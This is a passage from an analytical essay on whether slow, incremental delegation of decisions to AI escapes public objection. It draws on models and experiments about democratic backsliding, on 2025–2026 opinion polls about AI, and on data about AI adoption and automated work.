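U(x₀, x₀) < U(x₁, x₀) ≤ U(x₁, x₁) < U(x₂, x₁) ≤ U(x₂, x₂)

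Each "<" is a step that people want, and each "≤" is the effect of getting used to it. Satisfaction rises with each step and never falls, so the sequence cannot return to x₀. Von Weizsäcker takes this as a reason to regard the end of the sequence as better than the beginning.

In the basic model of delegation, people want none of the steps and put up with them only because the gap stays within their tolerance. Delegation could reach 60 percent at the same speed whether people want the steps or only tolerate them, but a poll could distinguish the two cases. The median person says there is too little delegation or about the right amount if people want the steps, and says "about right" while leaning toward "too much" if people only tolerate them. Von Weizsäcker's argument applies only to steps that people want, so it gives no reason to call reaching 60 percent an improvement when people only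 tolerate the steps.

It may not be enough in the first case either. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg points out that people at the start of the sequence prefer where they are to where it ends, so the judgment that the end is better is the economist's, not theirs. Someone could use that judgment to justify forcing them straight to the end, as a parent makes a child play the piano. Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people who know their preferences will change would choose an improvement sequence over staying put. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. A bank customer might likewise welcome each small increase in automation but refuse to start if shown the 60 percent in advance.

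Von Weizsäcker expects democratic majorities to vote for what they already have. He counts it as a strength of markets that firms can go ahead with projects a majority would have rejected, and that people then come to approve of them. Most AI delegation also goes ahead without a vote. But habit can protect limits on delegation as well. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences adapt to them. People who had lived for years with a law requiring a human to sign off on loan refusals might defend it out of habit, as others defend automation.

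### A threat followed by a retreat

A leader can also make people content with a change by first making them expect something worse. Grillo and Prato (2023), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model an elected leader and many citizens. Most citizens and most leaders dislike any weakening of democracy, but a minority of each would accept it for the sake of radical policies. Citizens do not know which kind of leader they have.

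The leader moves first and either respects democratic norms or challenges them, for instance by suspending parliament. Citizens see this and form an expectation of how far the leader will go. The leader then chooses how much damage to do, from 1 for going all the way down to δ for retreating as far as possible. δ is small when courts and other checks are strong. Finally, citizens decide whether to support the leader, and their verdict is

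outcome + η × (outcome − expected outcome)

where η is the weight of relief or disappointment.

Suppose a citizen has no stake in the leader's policies, δ is 0.2 and η is 0.5. If the leader respects the norms, the citizen's verdict is 0. If the leader instead issues a challenge, the citizen expects damage of 0.9, and the leader then retreats, the verdict is −0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.15. The citizen thinks better of the leader than if the leader had respected the norms, even though democracy is weaker.

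The central condition of the model is

η ≥ δ/(2 − δ)

Grillo and Prato derive a condition under which some leaders challenge democratic norms and then stop short. They ask whether a leader who is only just willing to carry out a challenge would rather surprise citizens by retreating. With δ at 0.2, the condition requires η to be at least 0.11. If η is smaller, every leader who issues a challenge also carries it out. Citizens expect this, so they never feel relief.

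The leader gains support overall only if relief outweighs the damage, meaning that η times the difference between expected damage and δ exceeds δ. Then even some leaders who would rather leave democracy alone find a challenge worthwhile. For this to happen, citizens must be unsure enough about the leader to fear the worst. Strong checks can make such challenges more common, because a retreat then does little damage and brings great relief.

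Grillo and Prato's best example is Boris Johnson. In August 2019 his government had the British Parliament suspended for five weeks, shortly before the deadline for leaving the European Union. His net approval, the percentage who approved minus the percentage who did not, fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful on September 24, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2. But he also reached a withdrawal agreement with the European Union that October, so relief is not the only possible reason for the rise. In Poland, the governing party dropped a near-total ban on abortion in 2016 after mass protests. Its support fell from about 40 percent to 35, then recovered to 38.

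In this model, people's reference point for judging a change can shift in a single day, before they have experienced anything new. A bank that announced it would automate all its lending and then stopped at 40 percent might be thanked for its restraint, regardless of the critical speed. But the bank would first have to alarm people, so it could not do this quietly. Grillo and Prato also examine *desensitization*, the closest of their mechanisms to adaptation, in which each challenge dulls the emotional response to the next. They reject it as an explanation of cases like Johnson's, because a leader whose citizens grow numb has little reason to retreat. Their objection does not apply to firms that extend delegation slowly and never retreat.

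### Small steps that hide intentions

Small steps can also work by hiding where they lead. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Georg Vanberg, 2025) models this. The government reforms an institution, such as the courts, and citizens then decide whether to replace the government. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, in which the government is either an "ideologue", who wants only to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Citizens keep the government if the reform is no bigger than a certain limit. The limit is lower if they think a closet autocrat is more likely, and higher if they want a lot of policy change.

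A closet autocrat can therefore propose the same reform as an ideologue, the largest within the limit. Citizens re-elect the government and may regret it once they find out what it wanted. The limit resembles the tolerance θ, but it depends on how suspicious citizens are, and their preferences never change. A public misled in this way will want the earlier steps undone when it learns the truth, whereas a public that has adapted will not, even if it knows everything.

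In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) tested whether Americans recognize an early step toward backsliding. One group of respondents read that a party in another state had passed a measure allowing the legislature to review the vote count and reject election results. A second group also read that the party then lost the next election, claimed fraud on very little evidence and threw out the result. A control group read about a harmless action. In the control group, 44 percent saw a threat to democracy, compared with 65 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second. In another experiment, people were less alarmed by the early step when politicians presented it as good for democracy.

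So an early step provokes less alarm than the outcome it makes possible, but the difference was only 10 points, and nearly two thirds of people were already alarmed by the step. Support for the measure alone was 44.5 percent, about 11 points higher than for the measure and its consequence together. Who took the step mattered more, as respondents were 25 to 45 points more likely to support an action when their own party had taken it.

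### Six actions and a recall vote

Clayton's respondents each judged a single scenario, whereas Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, showed people a series of steps. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor of their own state who shared their views on taxes, immigration, schools and marijuana. Respondents who had a party were told the governor belonged to it. The governor took six actions, three months apart in the story, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

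Yeung had first asked 1,568 other Americans how harmful various actions were to democracy. The mildest of the six, rated 50 out of 100 on average, was barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help run elections. The worst, rated 68, was proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Some respondents saw the mildest action first, some saw the worst first, and some saw the actions in an irregular order. A fourth group read about a governor who did unpopular but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

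| Order of the actions | Chance of turning against the governor at any step, compared with the democratic governor | Never voted for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 37 percent higher | 18 to 19 percent |
| Worst first | 81 percent higher | 18 to 19 percent |
| Irregular | 43 percent higher | 18 to 19 percent |
| Democratic but unpopular actions | (baseline) | 40 percent |

More than 80 percent of people were thus willing at some point to remove a governor of their own political persuasion who weakened democracy. But 60 percent were also willing at some point to remove the governor who did nothing undemocratic. Asking people six times whether they want to remove someone may by itself produce many yeses, so the 21-point difference is the safer measure of the effect of the attacks on democracy.

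The order of the actions affected the timing. When the worst came first, 52 percent voted to remove the governor at once, and about 68 percent had done so by the second action. When the mildest came first, the figures were 30 and 46 percent. Starting small therefore delayed a majority by at least two steps, or six months in the story. Before the experiment, Yeung registered a prediction that a steady increase would protect the governor better than an irregular order. The difference was only 4 percent, which could be chance.

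Yeung suggests that a severe first action sets the standard by which people judge later ones. People might instead add up what the governor has done and object when the total passes some limit, which happens sooner if the worst comes first. The last column of the table fits this second explanation fairly well, since all three orders reach the same total by the sixth action. But the column would look the same if a fixed group of loyal supporters never voted for removal.

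Yeung's results give little support to the strategy of starting with something terrible and then seeming moderate by comparison. But they are not a fair test of Grillo and Prato's model, in which the leader retreats after one challenge, because Yeung's governor keeps attacking democracy every three months.

### Minutes and years

The delegation model predicts that the effects of actions add up without forgetting when people have had no time to adapt. If each of the governor's actions widens the opinion gap by one unit and people adapt at 20 percent a year, as in the earlier examples, six actions three months apart leave a gap of 5.3 units. Adaptation has removed only 0.7 units. If the actions came two years apart, the gap would never exceed about 3 units, however long they continued. A public that tolerates a gap of 4 units would object to the fifth quarterly action but to none of the slower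 ones.

Yeung's respondents actually saw all six within one survey, which gave them even less time to adapt. The experiment shows that evidence accumulates faster than people adapt within one sitting. It cannot show whether they would adapt over years, and Yeung's main measure would miss such adaptation because it keeps counting people after their first vote for removal, even if they later accepted the governor.

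The respondents also did not have to notice the governor's actions themselves. They read a neutral sentence about each one, with no other news in between and no speech by the governor to justify it, and then had to decide. Yeung assumes that the governor's opponents would keep reminding real voters of earlier actions, but the people who stopped remarking on unusual weather after a few years had nobody to remind them. If people fail to react to slow change because they stop noticing it, the experiment resembles a country that publishes the extent of AI delegation every year and asks its citizens to vote on it.

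### Who gets the blame

Yeung's respondents could add up six actions because the same governor took them all, and a recall vote needs an official to remove. If six banks each automate one kind of loan, the total is the same, but each bank has taken only one step, and a customer who leaves in protest may find that the next bank has done something similar. To object to the total, people would need somebody to publish it and a party or law to direct their objection at.

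One actor directs some AI delegation, such as a government that lets AI decide benefit claims or a company that supplies the same lending model to every bank. Yeung's results apply more directly to these cases and suggest that an actor who starts with the largest step will meet resistance soonest. Such an actor might also hide its intentions, or threaten something worse and then retreat, whereas a bank that automates to save money has no secret motive for the public to discover. Grillo, Luo and colleagues avoid the phrase "democratic erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, while every theory they review involves actors pursuing goals. Much AI delegation is closer to spontaneous, since nobody chooses the overall pace. Slowness could then lower resistance mainly because people adapt or fail to notice, and these models and experiments leave both explanations largely untested.

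It is also harder to agree on what counts as going too far. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that even people committed to defending democracy often disagree about whether a legal-looking step threatens it. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which this doubt protects leaders, because citizens who hear of a controversy must still decide whether it is serious enough to act on. Yeung's respondents at least had a rough shared sense of which actions were worse. No constitution sets out how many loans a machine may decide, and a borrower, a loan officer and a regulator might each think a different step went too far.

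## What surveys and political reactions show about AI

Most Americans still have complaints about AI, which suggests they have not got used to it. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27 percent answered "about right", and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

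AP-NORC asked how fast AI is developing, and "too fast" led "too slow" by 56 points. That lead doesn't measure the opinion gap, which is about how much people have delegated. A citizen who worries about automated loans may think AI already decides too many, may accept today's share but think it is rising too quickly, or may accept both but fear what AI will do in 20 years. The thermostatic model is about citizens who want AI to decide fewer loans now, and most polls about AI don't single them out.

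### What "too fast" measures

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result as AP-NORC, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 19 percent at about the right pace, while 16 percent were not sure. The two polls offered different answer choices, so comparing them cannot show whether the share who say "too fast" rose between February and September.

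If a pollster asked only about speed, people with an opinion gap would probably say "too fast", because that is the closest answer to "too much". But people without a gap, who are happy with today's level of delegation, might also say "too fast" because they think laws and job training need time to catch up. A majority for "too fast" is therefore compatible with an opinion gap but isn't enough to show that one exists.

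The difference matters because a slowdown can satisfy the public without reducing delegation. With the earlier tolerance of 15 points and adaptation rate of 0.2 a year, if delegation grows by 4 points a year, the gap settles at 20 points and people object. If firms then halve that growth to 2 points a year, the gap returns to within the tolerance after about three and a half years, while delegation keeps rising.

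A complete pause would work faster. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in its development until it is proven safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If a pause also stopped delegation from growing, a gap of 20 points would shrink to 15 in about a year and a half. At that point people would stop asking for less delegation, although AI would still be making every decision it made before the pause.

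Fear of the future has a different effect. Suppose people compare what they want today with the level they expect H years from now, and assume that growth will continue at its present speed. They then react to a gap of v/α + vH, and

critical speed = θ/(1/α + H)

If people look 5 years ahead (H = 5), the critical speed falls from 3 points a year to 1.5, and if they look 20 years ahead, it falls to 0.6. Looking ahead has the same effect as a longer memory, and including it is one way to quantify Jedlička's point that people respond to where they think AI is going. The formula assumes that people ignore how much they will get used to in the meantime, which is probably too strong.

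McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 percent of U.S. adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 32 percent of the public thought AI was already mainly replacing workers, and 47 percent thought it would be in five years. These shares could rise even if nobody wanted less delegation than there is now.

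### Repeated questions since 2021

Only surveys that repeat their questions can show whether a gap is closing. The Pew Research Center has the longest American series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a project with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same set of questions in April 2025 and March 2026.

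| Percentage of American adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | – | – | – | – | 73 | 79 |
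| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 56 | 70 |

The 2021 figure in the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the November 2021 question began by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The wording has stayed the same since December 2022.

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly moved since. In the basic model, concern stays flat once the gap settles, but the timing does not fit. If delegation had started to grow steadily when ChatGPT came out, and people adapted at 20 percent a year, the gap in June 2026 would have been about four times as large as in August 2023. For the gap to settle by August 2023, people would have had to adapt within three or four months, faster than drivers did in Stockholm.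 More likely, Americans reacted to the news that such systems existed, as they reacted to defense budgets before the money was spent, and then kept their opinion. In that case, we can learn little about adaptation from the flat line.

In Gallup's series, the share of people who saw AI as doing more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by 8 points in the following year. The fall looks more like adaptation. But if the public was steadily getting used to AI, the share would not have risen again unless delegation had sped up or something else had changed.

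Quinnipiac's figures suggest that people's expectations of AI got worse without any increase in the effect they noticed. The share who expected more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, but the share who said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" stayed at 21 percent, and the share who said "some" slipped from 32 to 29. Most of the shift came from people who had not had an opinion, whose share fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share who expected more good than harm dropped only from 38 to 34.

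Not every poll found that opinion had worsened. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same as in September 2025. In the same survey, YouGov asked about companies' investment in AI, using the "too much or too little" form that Wlezien relied on. Fifty-four percent thought companies were investing too much, 22 percent thought the amount was right and 4 percent thought it was too little. In April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) put these figures at 48, 24 and 3 percent. The 6-point drop in "too much" could be chance. Investment also differs from delegation, since a firm can spend billions on data centers before anyone delegates any decisions to AI.

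Outside the United States the evidence is thinner and more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites surveys by the polling firm Ipsos in 30 countries. In many of them, more people thought in 2025 than in 2022 that the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks. People there may have got used to AI or found it useful. But in Britain, 62 percent of people say that products and services using AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

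The British government runs its own yearly survey of public attitudes to AI. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, summarizes the December 2024 wave, which had over 5,000 respondents. Almost all of them had heard of AI, but this had evidently not put them at ease, since concerns dominated their views of it.

### Young and old

The steady Pew average hides opposite movements. These are the percentages in each age group who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park:

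| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 changed as adaptation predicts. It jumped in 2023 and then fell every year, until it was only 4 points above its 2022 level. If it was returning to that level, the adaptation time was about two years, close to the estimate for driverless taxis in San Francisco. People around this age still worry about AI, though. Gallup found that among people aged 45 to 59, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 75 to 84 percent between 2025 and 2026.

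Adults under 30 moved in the opposite direction, although shifting baselines should make them the easiest to satisfy. Now 55 percent of them are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39 percent two years earlier. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good similarly rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

New 18-year-olds cannot account for all of the 16-point rise in concern in Pew's figures. They replaced only about 15 percent of the 18-to-29 age group between August 2024 and June 2026. Even if all of them were concerned, they would have raised the figure by less than 10 points, assuming the people who turned 30 had opinions typical of the group. The rest of the rise must come from young people who changed their minds, unless sampling error explains part of it.

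Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so lack of experience with AI does not explain why young adults changed their minds. Worry about jobs is a more plausible reason. In McClain and Park's figures, 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent in 2024. Gallup found that the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a single year. Young adults may start out wanting less delegation than they find, which would raise the share of objectors over time instead of shrinking it. They may also become less worried once they have jobs, and we cannot tell which will happen from four years of data.

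### Users and non-users

If people get used to AI by living with it, heavy users should mind it least. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared heavy and light users in a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users a few times at most.

| Percentage who | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
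|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be bad for the country | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Expect AI to be bad for jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Expect AI to be bad for privacy | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

Heavy users of AI view it much more favorably than people who never use it, but they are just as worried about jobs and privacy and nearly as likely to want more regulation. Passengers of driverless cars likewise thought better of the cars but still wanted manual control. Using a tool may make people trust it more without making them want less control over it.

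As with driverless cars, the heavy users may have liked AI to begin with. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February or March and again in the summer, but each time they grouped them by their current use. A better test would follow people whose employer or bank introduced AI without asking them.

Such a test would also come closer to measuring the delegation that matters here, which is delegation by banks, employers and governments. People largely decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, so their own use is seldom far above what they want. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5 percent said they hurt it. Asked about the next 20 years, 31 percent expected AI to be bad for them personally, while 40 percent expected it to be bad for society. A gap between actual and preferred delegation can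 therefore open mainly over what institutions delegate, and questions about people's own habits won't measure it.

Some Britons expect to use more AI than they want. King's College London found that 48 percent would rather avoid technologies that rely on AI, and 26 percent disagreed that they would use AI in the future. So at least 22 percent would rather avoid AI but don't rule out using it. This was the first wave of a new tracker, and later waves could show whether that group shrinks.

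### Which tasks people would hand over

Measuring L* would require knowing what percentage of loans, diagnoses or hiring decisions people want AI to handle, and none of the trackers records this. The closest data show which uses people would allow. In YouGov's April survey of 1,082 American citizens, each of whom saw a random selection of the items, 39 percent thought publicly available AI tools should be allowed to give investment advice and 34 percent thought they should not. The figures were 27 and 45 percent for personalized legal advice, 18 and 59 percent for definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans, and 8 and 73 percent for recommending how people should vote.

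People care about how much work is delegated to AI as well as what kind. In YouGov's questions about filmmaking, 65 percent accepted AI translation of subtitles, 33 percent accepted a script written by AI, and 14 percent accepted a film in which AI-generated characters replaced all the actors. Pollsters could repeat these questions every year to track how the line between acceptable and unacceptable moves, which would be much more useful than asking again how concerned people are.

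People already use AI for things that many would not permit. Thirty percent of YouGov's respondents had got health advice from AI, and another 22 percent would consider it. Only 27 percent thought AI tools should be allowed to provide medical information even without a definitive diagnosis, while 54 percent thought they should not. This is better evidence of an opinion gap than any answer about speed, because it concerns something AI does now. But respondents may have pictured different uses when answering the two questions, such as asking about a headache in one and replacing a doctor in the other.

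In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans how well AI does particular tasks compared with people, but not whether it should be allowed to do them. The share who think AI does worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 points for financial advice and 5 points for medical advice. Most of that shift was toward the view that AI does about as well as people, and the share who think it does better barely grew. Opinion did not shift on recommending whom to hire. Americans still rate AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. They are slowly becoming more willing to believe that AI can do these tasks, but their concern about AI in general has not fallen.

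One poll question comes close to measuring surprise rather than dislike. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 percent about as fast and 8 percent more slowly. About half the public had not come to see the pace as normal, unlike the people who stopped tweeting about cold weeks.

### How governments have responded

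The American federal government has not responded to the public on the overall pace of AI. Fortune reports that even leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so regulation can catch up. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Two thirds of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

Voters who want a correction also lack a party to bring it about. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trust the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. AI is not clearly the kind of partisan issue on which Coggins and colleagues expect the thermostat to work.

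Part of the public's discontent may still depend on which party holds the presidency. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans, who used to be the more skeptical party. If a Democrat won the White House, some of this dissatisfaction could disappear without any change in how much people delegate to AI.

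Governments have responded on narrower matters. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These bans limit delegation, since essay writing is work students used to do themselves, although a school can't easily stop a child from using a chatbot at home.

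The school bans look more like a response to slow accumulation than to a single incident. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent in the year before March 2026. In YouGov's April survey, 55 percent thought it was a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, and 16 percent thought it was a good idea. Unlike the loan market, a school district also has a single authority that can forbid the practice and that parents can blame. The polls do not show whether public opinion or the districts' own judgment about learning influenced the bans more.

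Opposition to the data centers that run AI has grown faster than any other complaint in these surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February–March 2026 to 61 percent in June–July. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among heavy users of AI and people who never use it. Fortune reports that data centers became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections.

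But opinions of AI itself did not worsen in those four months. In the first Annenberg survey, 42 percent expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 39 percent in the second, a difference that could be chance. So this opposition probably comes more from the buildings than from a gap over delegation. In the same surveys, 38 percent expected AI to be bad for household utility costs and 48 percent expected it to be bad for the environment. No accident seems to have prompted the opposition, and neighbors have a visible target each time a company proposes a site.

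Blocking a data center could slow delegation by making computing scarcer and more expensive, though the company can build elsewhere. But blocking it does not take any decision back from AI. In the model, it would lower v a little, which, as with a slowdown, could leave the public more content with a level of delegation that kept rising.

A European ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The likely trigger was an international scandal around the start of 2026, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, undressed women and children in photographs at users' request. Americans would largely agree with the ban, since 76 percent of YouGov's respondents thought AI tools should not be allowed to make such images of real adults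 and 90 percent said the same for children.

The ban removes a harmful use of AI but hardly reduces delegation, because few people did this work before. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include those that judge whether a person is creditworthy, and the duties include human oversight. European lawmakers acted quickly on an abuse that shocked people but delayed the rules for the gradual kind of delegation in the loan example. We would expect this if shocks provoke a response and slow growth does not, though lobbying or unfinished technical standards may explain the delay better than a lack of public interest.

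On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was responding to something that had not happened yet, warning that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

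The call has not reduced delegation so far. It resembles the fear of future harm in the polls more than a complaint about how many decisions AI makes today, and such a fear can lead a government to act while delegation is still low. A principle that humans must keep control could also be compatible with almost any share of automated loan decisions. To change that share, a government would have to turn the principle into a rule, for example that a bank employee must review every refusal and have the time and authority to overturn it.

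## How fast delegation to AI is growing, set against the threshold

AI delegation in the United States is growing by half a point a year or by more than ten points a year, depending on what is counted. The critical speed in the earlier examples, 3 points a year, lies between these figures, so whether the model predicts an objection varies largely with the measure used.

### How many people and firms use AI

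The fastest growth is in the share of people who use AI at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. That share rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with 9.9 points of the rise in the last year. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, tracks the share of employed people who use it for their job. Use at work dipped in late 2024, but in the year to the second quarter of 2026 it grew slightly faster than overall use, from 35.1 to 45.2 percent.

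The Census Bureau asks about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". Under that wording, the share of users grew from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, or about 3 points a year (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The figure then jumped to about 18 percent because the bureau began asking about AI in any business function.

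Growth is faster under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Census figures, puts the share of businesses using AI at 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026, a rise of about 8 points a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows faster growth among businesses with at least 250 employees, where the share using AI rose from around 30 percent in February to around 40 percent in October, or about 15 points a year.

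The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9 percent of businesses in finance and insurance, the sector that makes the loans in the earlier example, were using AI in early May 2026. That was not significantly different from December. But about 39 percent of the sector's businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and if they all did so, growth would reach 10 percentage points a year.

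### Why use is a poor measure of delegation

A bank counts as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo or a model decides every loan. Adoption figures also vary greatly with the unit counted. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI, 55.9 percent of the businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, and the Census figure for early May was 19.8 percent.

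The following figures are compatible because they measure different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. A Federal Reserve note summarized by TechInformed estimates that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, when about 41 percent of workers used it for work. Someone can therefore work at a firm that uses AI without delegating any work to it.

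AI use is also shallow. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers, showing them the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asking which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. At least a fifth of the workers who did a task used AI for it on more than 40 percent of tasks. At least half did so on fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and no task exceeded 70 percent. Workers also used AI less than researchers had predicted for prescribing medical treatments, one of the tasks Americans are least willing to let AI do.

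Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the past three years.

Hours of AI use are a closer measure of delegation. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year, depending on the starting quarter. But this share overstates delegation, because a worker who spends an hour on a letter with AI's help has not delegated the whole hour.

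The time saved is a better guide. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The reported savings rose from 1.4 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about half a point a year. Workers guess the extra hours themselves and answer in broad brackets.

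The time-savings figure, from the best series on hours, has a more serious gap. It counts only work in which a person used AI, so it leaves out a loan model that runs overnight without a loan officer, which is the kind of delegation that matters most for the loan example.

### Work that people hand over whole

The best evidence on work that AI does with little human help comes from developers' records of their own products. Each developer's records cover only its own customers, most of whom are not typical of the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts a conversation as *automated* if the user asks for a finished task and contributes little along the way. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automated, compared with about 50 percent of use in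 its chat application.

This share can also fall. In a later report on the same index, Anthropic found that conversations in which people learned something or worked back and forth with Claude had grown to just over half of all conversations in the chat application, while business use through the programming interface stayed mostly automated.

People can also delegate more by switching to another product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares chat with Claude Code, an *agent*, or program that carries out a series of actions by itself. When people wanted a blog post, the median chat took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session took one instruction. A survey of AI users would record no change if someone switched from chat to Claude Code.

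Experienced Claude Code users delegate more than new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Someone who starts three sessions every working day reaches 750 in about a year, so their delegation grows by 20 points a year. At one session a day it takes three years, or about 7 points a year. The share across all users grows more slowly because new users keep arriving. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

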